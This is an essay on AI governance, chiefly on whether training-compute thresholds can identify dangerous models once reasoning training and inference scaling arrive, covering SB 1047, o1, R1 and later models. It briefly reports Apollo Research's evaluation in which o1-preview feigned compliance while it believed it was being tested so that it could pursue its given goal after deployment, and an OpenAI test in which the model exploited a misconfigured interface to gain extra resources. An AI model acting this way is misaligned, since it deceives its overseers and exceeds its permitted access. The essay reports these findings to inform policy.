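Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defended compute thresholds on mostly practical grounds. A developer can calculate training compute easily and estimate it before training starts, because companies plan expensive runs carefully. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the weights, while the model is in training. Cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

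Training compute is only indirectly linked to danger. More compute reliably lowers a model's average prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Because each of these links is imperfect, Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger notification and closer study, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needed. One precedent they cite is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not the platform has done any harm.

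They also thought the count should cover pretraining alone, contrary to Recital 111, because the established statistical relationships between compute and performance concern pretraining. Fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of, so including it would change the total little. Many downstream companies fine-tune the same model, and requiring each one to measure and report its compute would be very burdensome. The argument that fine-tuning changes the total little holds only while post-training remains a small part of it.

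Heim and Koessler cited the estimate of 5 to 20 times from Davidson and colleagues, and proposed allowing for enhancements when choosing the threshold. If regulators believe that today's enhanced models become worrying at 10^26 operations, they could set the threshold at 10^25 to leave room for techniques that nobody has invented yet. Testers would apply the best available enhancements to models above the threshold and periodically retest enhanced versions.

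Heim and Koessler doubted that enhancements would let a model skip several generations of scaling, because a competitor with ten times as much pretraining can use the same techniques, and some of them work better on larger models. This is a good reason to expect compute to keep identifying the *most* capable models. It is a weaker reason to expect compute to identify dangerous ones, because danger depends on what a model can do and not on its rank. If helping to make a weapon takes a fixed level of skill, enhancements will eventually bring models below the compute threshold up to that level, even if larger models remain well ahead. Heim and Koessler accepted that pretraining might come to matter less, but expected any such change to be gradual.

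### Objections from Cohere

In July 2024, the language-model developer Cohere published *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer critical of compute thresholds. It draws on a longer paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by Sara Hooker, who led the company's research arm. Cohere had a commercial interest in how governments regulated models, but most of its objections are technical and others can check them.

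One objection is that small models often beat large ones. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. The example is weaker than it looks because the number of weights is not the same as training compute. A small model trained on a lot of data can take more operations than a large one trained on little. Aya 23 is also newer and benefited from better methods. Comparisons like this are good evidence that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but weaker evidence about whether compute can distinguish between models of the same year.

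Cohere's points about work done outside pretraining are stronger. It listed fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning, tool use and training on another model's outputs as ways to raise performance without a matching rise in training compute. It also noted that generating several answers and choosing the best uses compute that isn't counted as training. Companies could keep training compute just below the threshold and make up the difference with other techniques. Heim and Koessler had called compute hard to game because cutting it makes a model less capable. That is true if everything else stays the same, but the figures from Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer could often recover the lost capability cheaply, at least on some tasks.

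The primer also argued that risk depends on where people use a model. Cohere compared judging a model by its compute to judging electricity by its wattage without asking whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a dangling live wire. This argument is persuasive for errors in hospital software, but less so for the dangers that concerned Anderljung and colleagues, because someone who wants help with a weapon can ask for it through an ordinary chat window.

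As an alternative, Cohere suggested a moving threshold that would cover models with top scores on regularly updated benchmarks. This would track capability better and reflect gains from post-training. But nobody can know a model's score before training it, so regulators could not use this threshold to require precautions during training. Heim and Koessler favoured adding capability tests after the compute filter for much the same reason. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether training compute, a crude measure, was good enough to start with.

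### The supporters' letter and the veto

By the summer of 2024, supporters of SB 1047 were stressing how little it demanded. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They noted that it created no licensing regime, required no government permission to train or release a model, and relied on companies to assess their own risks. A year earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had discussed licences as a serious option for the riskiest activities.

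The letter called the bill "light-touch", which was fair in the sense that developers would not have needed permission to release a model. The bill did prohibit releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the company would have made that decision itself, and the state's attorney general could then have sued. The letter still based its case for urgency on new models, warning that rejecting the bill would look worse within a year, when the next generation came out.

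Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so might give the public "a false sense of security". He added that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wrote that rules should rest on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

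Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and thought a state law might be warranted if Congress did nothing. The following year he signed a different frontier AI law, SB 53.

His message didn't discuss fine-tuning, scaffolds or inference, although OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, earlier that month. His point about smaller models still applies to these methods, because they can make a model below the threshold dangerous. SB 1047 was more exposed to this objection than the AI Act. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, but the bill gave it no power to lower the $100 million cost test or to designate an individual model. The European Commission could have designated a model that cost $20 million to train and later proved able to help with a biological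 weapon, but California would have needed a new law to cover it.

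## How o1 and o3 were used in policy arguments, 2024–2025

On 12 September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Governor Newsom's decision, OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1. Much of the model's improvement over earlier ones came from work after pretraining. Within days, supporters of frontier AI regulation cited o1 as a reason to hurry, while a critic cited it as proof that the rules under discussion would not work.

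### What OpenAI reported

Users had been telling language models to think step by step since 2022, and OpenAI made this part of training. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes training o1 with reinforcement learning on *chains of thought*, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers. o1 got better at correcting its own mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones and switching to another approach when one failed. OpenAI gave few other details of the method.

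Two charts in the announcement mattered most for policy. Both show o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. In one, accuracy rises with the compute OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning, and in the other it rises with the compute the model used while answering. The compute axis is logarithmic in both, and the points lie close to a straight line, so roughly

*accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)*

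where *a* and *b* are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. If the first tenfold increase took a model from 40% to 55%, it would need another, a hundredfold in all, to reach 70%. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI left the amounts of compute off its charts. The relationship also has to flatten eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

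OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main model at the time:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview (released in September) | o1 (released in December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 13% | 57% | 83% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

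These scores were a large jump in 2024, though later models have far surpassed them. OpenAI had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA questions, and o1 outscored them.

The scores also depended on how much computation went into each problem. When a separate scoring function ranked 1,000 of o1's answers to each AIME problem, accuracy rose to 93%. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the field, with 50 submissions per problem, and 362 points, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000.

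The improvement was uneven. Human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some writing tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reports only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced results for o1's successor, o3. The model scored 76% on ARC-AGI, and 88% when it used about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. According to its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the company had again trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The released version could also search the web and run code while reasoning.

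### The "medium" rating

Under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories. In its September system card, a report on the models' tests and safeguards, OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini "medium" for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It rated both "low" for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. GPT-4o had been "low" for these weapons, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42*.

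The weapons rating rested on the fairly narrow finding that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI thought the added risk was limited because such experts already know a great deal, but it called the ability a possible leading indicator of what was to come. It concluded that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace.

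Some reports made this sound broader. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk*, which relied on a *Financial Times* story, said the technology had "meaningfully improved" experts' ability to create bioweapons. OpenAI had tested plans and answers to questions, but had not measured whether the models helped anyone get further in a laboratory.

OpenAI (2024) gave the full o1 the same ratings in a second system card that December. The smaller o3-mini, released in January 2025, was the first of these models to be rated "medium" for autonomy as well, according to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*.

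### The argument for urgency

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who signed the August letter for SB 1047, was among the first to connect o1 with the bill. Benzinga reported that he responded to the weapons rating by stressing the urgency of legislation like SB 1047. He also sent a statement to Business Insider, which quoted it in *AI 'godfather' says OpenAI's new model may be able to deceive* (2024). It focused on deception, and in it he called for much stronger safety tests. He argued that "regulatory oversight is necessary right now" because scientists do not know how to make sure that AI will behave as intended.

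His concern about deception came from experiments by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for hidden misbehaviour. Apollo strongly urged o1-preview to pursue a goal, then let it find a file showing that its developers wanted something else. In some runs, when the model had evidence that it was still being tested, it did what the developers wanted, reasoning that this would get it deployed and let it pursue the goal Apollo had given it later. Apollo designed the scenarios to elicit this behaviour and did not believe o1-preview could cause a catastrophe this way.

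Bengio already supported the bill before o1 was public. In August, Bengio (2024) called the bill "a crucial, light touch and measured first step" in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. o1 gave him a current example with a risk rating from its developer, whereas the August letter had pointed to models expected within a year.

The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, had a direct stake in the bill because its sister organisation co-sponsored it. After the veto, the Center observed in its newsletter that a "medium" rating triggered none of OpenAI's procedural safety commitments, but suggested that a "high" rating might not be far off. OpenAI came to a similar view, warning by June 2025 that future models would carry a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*).

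Two months earlier, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) had gone further in *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. They wrote that people had long advised waiting until AI showed dangerous capabilities, and that those capabilities "may be arriving now". Their AI Frontiers article reports that o1 scored about 87% on a test of the theory behind weapons development, compared with 60% for human experts. They put more weight on a newer test of practical virology, in which leading models beat human scientists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

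Bengio made his fullest argument in *AI can learn to think before it speaks* (Bengio, 2024), published in the *Financial Times* on 19 November 2024. He compared older language models with quick, intuitive human thinking and o1 with deliberate reasoning. He described time spent thinking as a new form of scaling, alongside more data and larger models. As evidence, he cited the majority-vote AIME scores of 13% and 83%. He warned that o1 was better at deceiving people, that its weapons rating had reached the highest level at which OpenAI would release a model, and that its programming skill could speed up AI research. He conceded that o1 still struggled with complex plans.

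Bengio concluded that better reasoning makes it "all the more urgent to regulate AI models". The evidence supports that urgency better than it supports any particular law. He did not discuss which models a law should cover, or whether the bill he had supported two months earlier would have covered o1.

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, was finished on 5 December 2024, two weeks before OpenAI announced o3's results. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning, including a breakthrough that many experts, himself among them, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to assume that AI had become more capable since the report was written. He also cautioned that nobody yet had evidence of what o3 could do outside tests,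 so its results neither confirmed nor ruled out major new risks.

Later editions made this a finding about the whole field. An October 2025 update and the 2026 edition both attributed recent progress mainly to reasoning training and extra inference compute. These reports are good evidence that abilities rise after pretraining. They do not recommend particular policies, so Bengio and others speak for themselves when they argue from this evidence to a legal duty.

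### Ball's argument against model-based rules

Dean Ball, a policy researcher and regular critic of SB 1047, responded a week after the release in *An Extraordinary Alien*, published in Hyperdimensional. He argued that o1 had ended the "first era" of AI policy, in which governments tried to regulate only the largest models. In his view, that approach assumed that developers could significantly improve a model only by making it larger, and that training compute determines what a model can do. He thought o1 had refuted the first assumption and complicated the second.

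Ball suspected that o1-preview and o1-mini fell below every compute threshold then in force or under discussion, including the EU's 10^25 operations. o1-mini impressed him most. It beat GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest of Meta's Llama models on AIME, and it ran so fast that he guessed it might almost fit on a home computer. A future model of that size could have dangerous programming skills and still be far too small for any law to cover.

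A government could try to regulate inference instead. Ball objected that it would then have to monitor all use of language models, or make developers and cloud companies do so. He argued that this would invade privacy and drive users towards systems beyond the state's reach. He preferred to regulate what people do with AI and to make society "robust" through technical standards, clear liability, public computing infrastructure and defences against deepfakes. He didn't oppose every duty on developers, and later co-wrote a proposal to regulate large AI companies as entities.

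Ball's first point depends partly on how one describes the other side's position. Heim and Koessler had called training compute a crude first filter, and Anderljung and colleagues had listed step-by-step prompting and scaffolds among the ways to improve a model. Both papers' arguments required only that dangerous abilities would appear first in models above the threshold, not that size was the only route to capability. If Ball was right about o1's compute, o1 was a counterexample even to this weaker assumption, at least for the modest ability behind its "medium" rating.

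Outsiders could only guess how much compute OpenAI had used. One of the company's two charts shows accuracy rising with more reinforcement learning, which is a form of training. So a rule that counts all training compute before release, as the EU's does, might eventually cover a small model that had gone through enough reinforcement learning.

The surveillance objection is strong for models with published weights, since users can run them privately. It is weaker for o1, which customers reached through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI was already monitoring use and suspending people for misuse, as it explained in the December card. A regulator could also have a model tested with a large inference budget before release, which requires no monitoring of users. Such a test covers only budgets up to what the testers can afford, so part of Ball's problem remains.

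### The reply in defence of thresholds

In October 2024, after the veto, the AI policy newsletter Transformer published *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. The article's defence of thresholds concerns "anticipated" risks, meaning dangerous abilities that models do not yet have but may soon acquire. Regulators would set a threshold between the compute of GPT-4 and the expected compute of GPT-5, and developers would test every model above it. If the tests found nothing dangerous, regulators would raise the threshold for the next generation. Restrictions would depend only on the test results.

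The article supports such a filter for the same reason as Heim and Koessler, which is that it spares small companies the cost of testing. The article adds that other possible filters, such as the number of users, can often be measured only after release, when the harm may already have begun.

The article's one-paragraph reply to the objection based on o1 is that governments could count reinforcement learning compute, or even inference compute, toward the threshold, or they could extend the rules to any model as capable as those above the threshold. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge".

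These remedies differ in how practical they are. Counting reinforcement learning is easy because a developer knows how much it has done before it releases a model. Inference compute has no fixed total at release, since one customer may ask o1 a single question while another has it answer the same question 1,000 times. Toby Ord later examined how this affects thresholds. The rule about matching abilities would catch a small, capable model, but only after somebody tests it, which brings back some of the work the filter was meant to avoid. General benchmarks that take little work to run could do this first sorting, provided they track the dangerous abilities reasonably well.

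### Was o1 a surprise?

The method should not have surprised specialists. Ball himself wrote that people had long believed extra thinking time would help, although nobody had publicly shown by how much. In his *Financial Times* article, Bengio traced the idea of learning to search through possible actions to AlphaGo, the 2015 Go-playing program. The estimates Davidson and colleagues published nine months before o1 included large gains from step-by-step reasoning and choosing among many answers.

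Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain of early reasoning models at roughly 10 on one science test and two mathematics tests, within the range of 5 to 20 that Davidson and colleagues had found for several cheap techniques. The comparison is rough because all three tests depend on the kind of reasoning that OpenAI had trained its models to do.

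But a general expectation that something will help is of little use to a regulator, who needs to know when it will help and with what. Sequoia Capital's *Training Data Noam Brown*, a summary of an interview with three researchers who worked on o1, mentions that the model's approaches to problems sometimes surprised OpenAI's own researchers. Sequoia is an investor in OpenAI and had no reason to understate this. Bengio's remark about o3 is better evidence, because he was reporting that a result had contradicted his own recent expectations.

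No one could have predicted what to expect in biology from the AIME curve or the estimate of a tenfold gain. On the science questions, o1 improved from 60% to 93% in physics but only from 62% to 69% in biology, yet OpenAI raised its rating for biological threats. (The biology part of that test is small, so its scores are noisy.) Governments and companies had worried about help with biological weapons for more than a year, but had no way to tell which model would first provide it. In that limited sense, o1 fits the capability-surprise argument, though it is a much less dramatic case than an ability nobody had thought of.

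### What the tests before release found

OpenAI noticed the increased risk before it released the model, and published the rating on the day of release. This is what a testing requirement would be meant to achieve, and it counts in favour of testing.

The tests also turned up behavior that nobody had been looking for. OpenAI had given o1-preview a hacking exercise that required it to break into a program on another machine and read a hidden piece of text. The target failed to start because of a fault. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to launch a new copy of the target with a command that printed the text. OpenAI considered this harmless and close to ordinary system administration, but also saw elements of power seeking in it, since the model had gained access to more resources to reach its goal. A written forecast would very likely have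 missed this route.

This success is easy to overstate, partly because OpenAI ran many of the tests on a near-final version of the model. In hacking competitions, the near-final o1-preview solved 27% of high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of professional-level ones, while the final version solved 43% and 7.3%. OpenAI caught this gap by rerunning the tests, and it reported both sets of results. If it had tested only the near-final version, it would have understated the ability of the model it was about to release.

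Outside testers had little time to evaluate o1-preview. METR received an early version on 26 August and a later one on 3 September, and had to finish by 9 September. Transformer pointed out that week that this gave METR less than a week with the newer model. In a simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than the public models METR had tested. After METR adapted the scaffold, it did about as well as the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR believed that more inference compute or a little fine-tuning would improve its performance further, and could not confidently set an upper limit on its abilities.

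The December tests had the same weakness. METR tested an earlier version of the full o1 and estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model misused a tool. The US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes also tested o1 together before its release, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* says they had access for only a limited period. OpenAI told readers to treat its own results as a "lower bound", because other prompts, other scaffolds or longer runs could reveal more capability.

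The boundary between "medium" and "high" was uncertain. A "high" rating would have prevented OpenAI from releasing o1-preview until it had added safeguards to reduce the risk, while "medium" allowed the release. The essay *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* criticises the evidence on this point. OpenAI ruled out "high" on the grounds that novices would lack laboratory skills, but it was still developing a hands-on test of this when it released the model. The virology results that Hendrycks and Hiscott reported seven months later make OpenAI's reason look weaker, though a model's ability to answer questions about a failed experiment does not show that a novice could carry out an experiment.

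OpenAI's tests of o1 were good at detecting that the risk had increased, but they did not clearly establish how high it was. That may be enough for a rule that only requires disclosure, but not for one that forbids release above some level of risk.

### Why both sides could use the same model

A rule that applies to particular AI models needs a trigger, which determines which models it covers, and a duty, which specifies what their developers must do. Bengio used o1 mainly as evidence for the duty, because reasoning training had made the model more dangerous and tests had detected the increased danger. Ball used o1 as evidence against a compute threshold as the trigger, because the threshold would probably have missed it.

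Ball's and Bengio's claims are compatible. Ball did not dispute the weapons rating and considered the system card good news overall. Bengio's case for urgency does not depend on how a law counts computing operations. Someone who accepts both could want mandatory testing with a different trigger. The o1 case supports that position better than it supports a threshold based only on pretraining compute, or no testing at all. No law required OpenAI to run these tests, and if Ball's guess about o1's compute was right, SB 1047 would not have required them either.

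Ball's remaining objection is that a duty to test is less useful if many developers, some of them abroad, can soon reproduce the same ability. He predicted that a Chinese company would have a similar model within a few months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with results close to o1's, and published its weights for anyone to download. California could not have stopped that by regulating OpenAI. But OpenAI had rated o1-preview four months earlier, so governments had some warning of what a freely available model of that kind might do.

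## What inference scaling does to compute thresholds

R1 is also a useful test of compute thresholds, because DeepSeek published enough about it for outsiders to estimate its training compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token of training data for every weight in use. The model underneath R1 uses about 37 billion weights for each token and learned from about 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took roughly

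6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) ≈ 3.3×10^24 operations.

The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's V3 base model into R1 brings the total training compute to around 3.5×10^24 FLOP. This is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the 10^26 in American rules, yet R1 roughly matched the scores OpenAI had reported for o1.

Those scores show that a developer could come close to the frontier with a training run too small to trigger any of these rules. But they are mostly for mathematics, programming and science questions, so they don't prove that the thresholds missed a dangerous model.

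### Ord on inference at deployment

In February 2025, a month after R1's release, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that extra inference threatened the whole approach of regulating by compute thresholds. He published a milder revision, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, in October.

Ord starts from reports that developers had gained only modestly from pretraining models much larger than GPT-4, perhaps because they were short of good data. Meanwhile, o1 had improved with more inference. The effect on thresholds depends on whether developers spend the additional inference compute on deployment or training. Ord considers each case separately, though he expects a mixture.

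Suppose first that the underlying models barely improve and users get better results by spending more on each answer. The February version offers a rule of thumb for this case:

*effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference*

A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times its usual inference, an increase of four orders of magnitude, would perform roughly like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 operations, or about 10^27. M, trained with 6×10^24, would need about 56 times its usual inference to perform like a model at the 10^26 threshold. But 0.7 is a rough middle value. In the studies Ord relies on, a tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to between half and one order of magnitude of pretraining. Across that range, M would need from about 17 to 280 times its usual inference.

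Many techniques also stop helping after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and getting past that limit takes a lot of research. But these limits were rising quickly. OpenAI had shown that o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

Inference scaling has a mixed effect on open weights. If a model needs a lot of inference to perform well, having its weights is worth less, because anyone who downloads or steals them still has to pay to run the model at scale. In February, Ord concluded that open-weight models would become less dangerous. The October version adds an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons. They can afford a lot of inference for each question, so more of the available models become good enough. For the catastrophic risks that frontier rules address,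 this exception probably matters more than the general trend.

Heavy inference would also delay a new model's effects. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute, the chips that trained the model can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first systems to match people at some job might cost more than the people do, which would give governments time to study them before they spread. But companies can split inference across many smaller data centres, which makes it harder for governments to track.

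### Inference inside training

In Ord's other case, the developer uses the inference compute before release. A reasoning model writes large numbers of proofs and programs, and the developer checks them and trains the next model on the best ones. If this only relieves the shortage of training data, developers can scale up pretraining again and compute thresholds work much as before.

A more radical version repeats the cycle many times, as Google DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program's neural network could suggest a move immediately, but the program played better when it ran the network thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of this search, which improved its immediate suggestions, and then ran the search again with the better network. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had surpassed the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol,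 and the final network played at a professional level without any search. Developers might similarly train a language model to immediately give the answers that its predecessor reached only by reasoning at length. Ord didn't know whether this would work, and saw the lack of any successful example as a reason for caution.

Compute thresholds would in principle cover this case, because inference used in training counts as training compute and the total would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market, so a developer could complete several cycles without any outsider knowing. Progress would also become harder to predict. Each cycle might take much less time than a new pretraining run, and regulators would see only the last model in the series.

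In February, Ord had written of "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds. By October he thought that inference complicated the strategy but that governments need not abandon it. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference, so the most capable models will probably still be ones with a lot of training compute. This argument is close to Heim and Koessler's, and like theirs it doesn't help with a smaller model that is capable enough to be dangerous.

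### Caputo's pretraining frontier

Nicholas Caputo, at the same Oxford initiative, was more concerned with the effects on the industry. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) defines the *pretraining frontier* as the highest level of general ability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. If the leading companies got stuck there, others would catch up. The leaders would need fewer chips for pretraining, chips would become cheaper, and some of their researchers would leave to start rival companies. Regulators who had expected to watch a handful of firms would have to watch many, each trying a different way forward. They also could no longer roughly predict the results of the next training run from its size.

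Caputo treated this as one possibility among several. If inference chips became the new scarce resource, the large companies might keep their lead.

Several of Caputo's remedies would not depend on pretraining compute. Regulators could track new methods instead of individual companies, since there will probably be fewer methods than companies, and they could evaluate similar models as a group. A law could apply to models trained on particularly sensitive data, such as specialised biological data. Governments could pay for cheap automated evaluations that small developers could use. Caputo mostly rejected attempts to control the spread of ideas, because DeepSeek had reproduced o1's advance within months.

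The most direct reply to inference scaling is Caputo's proposal that cloud companies report customers whose inference on a model exceeds the compute used to train it by some margin. This would catch very large operations, but almost certainly not a person with one dangerous question. Running R1 takes roughly 7×10^10 operations per token, so a customer would have to generate nearly 50 trillion tokens to equal its training compute. Someone who had R1 answer one question 10,000 times, at 10,000 tokens an answer, would use about two millionths of that. Caputo acknowledged that dangerous uses might not need extraordinary amounts of compute, and that the monitoring would be more intrusive than today's rules. The monitoring would also miss anyone running R1 on their own machines.

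### Four ways around the count

Inference is only one of the ways to get more ability from less counted compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four and proposed a rule for each:

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Position under the EU AI Act | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Varies by task | Probably counts if done before deployment | In the US, count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
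| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Up to about 10 times | Not addressed | Cover the new model if the old one was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expanding a trained model with new weights | 20–76% | The added compute counts, but the Act makes no allowance for the saving | Lower the EU threshold to between 2×10^24 and 5×10^24 |
| Heavy inference | About 100 times; 1,000 to 10,000 times in mathematics and programming | Not counted | Convert the extra inference into training compute |

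The 15% comes from the relationship between compute and average prediction error. Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest increase in compute that would produce a statistically clear improvement, which they took to be a 2% fall in error. On the scaling law they used, that requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, or 14.4% more, which they rounded up. They wanted to exempt routine adaptation, and pointed out that one website alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. But average prediction error is a poor guide to the effect of reasoning training, which can greatly improve particular skills with much less compute.

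In distillation, a *student* model learns from the outputs of a *teacher*. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Orca, a student of ChatGPT and GPT-4 with about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private and sell only a student that falls below the threshold. The AI Act's recital on synthetic data seems to count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, but it doesn't mention the much larger amount used to train the teacher. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models. According to Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording.

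The rule for inference is the least workable of the four. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, Pistillo and Villalobos take about 10^11 operations as the normal amount of inference, which is roughly what such a model needs to produce a single token. An ordinary answer of 500 tokens uses between two and three orders of magnitude more, which on their conversion would add two orders of magnitude to the training count. Taken literally, the rule would put many ordinary chatbots over the threshold. A more realistic baseline could fix this, but it would not answer the objection Ord had raised in February, that a threshold is supposed to identify dangerous models, while one that includes inference depends on how somebody uses the model.

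### GPT-5 and the Claude models of 2026

Later figures from American developers suggest that R1 was not a special case, even though it came from a company with limited access to advanced chips.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Reasoning training let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training. Post-training would then cost 10% as much as pretraining, so even the 15% rule would not count it.

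Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have gone further by applying the new methods to a larger model, but that it was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data. These numbers cover only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. This increase doesn't fit Caputo's scenario, in which leading companies need fewer chips.

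Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Tripling post-training compute adds only 2% to the total when post-training makes up 1% of it, but nearly triples the total once post-training makes up most of it. OpenAI's next flagship model would therefore probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

Even so, some frontier models were still below 10^26 operations at the end of 2026. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, says the figure includes reinforcement learning, citing a clarification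 on Twitter. A commenter on the post noted that "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more.

Kaplan's disclosure is therefore consistent with the view that the very best models need the most compute, but it means that a leading company can release several highly capable models in a year without any of them reaching the threshold that California, New York and Illinois all use. The three states' laws put their strictest duties on large developers, so a model below the threshold may still come from a company they cover.

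Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories set themselves limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, the average error of a model at predicting text before any reinforcement learning. Loss has the advantage over compute of reflecting better pretraining methods as well as larger runs, but it does not reflect anything done after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores come from differing test set-ups, so small gaps mean little. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

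### What the repairs catch and miss

Counting all compute used before release, including reinforcement learning, is the easiest change, and the EU's rules already favor it. It works for models like Grok 4, for which xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. It will work for more models if post-training keeps growing. It doesn't cover R1, whose total is still below 10^25. If M's developer adds reasoning training that uses 10% as much compute as M's pretraining, M's total rises only to 6.6×10^24.

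Ord suggests adding a second, lower tier, so that a rule covers models above 10^26 operations of pretraining and also models above perhaps 10^24 whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would cover both R1 and M with its reasoning training. At the end of 2024 Pistillo and Villalobos knew of fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24, so the burden on regulators would have been manageable then. Ord worried that the rule would be more complicated and its boundary less clear. As reasoning training becomes routine, the extra condition will also exclude fewer models, until the rule is in effect a threshold of 10^24.

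The European Commission's guidelines on modified models address the narrower question of who is responsible for a model after a major retraining. Their threshold is a third of the original training compute, which would be about 1.2×10^24 operations for R1. A third is more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. The threshold exempts the many people who adapt a model with little compute, but it also misses low-compute fine-tuning that makes a model more dangerous. It doesn't cover scaffolds or larger inference budgets at all, because they involve no retraining.

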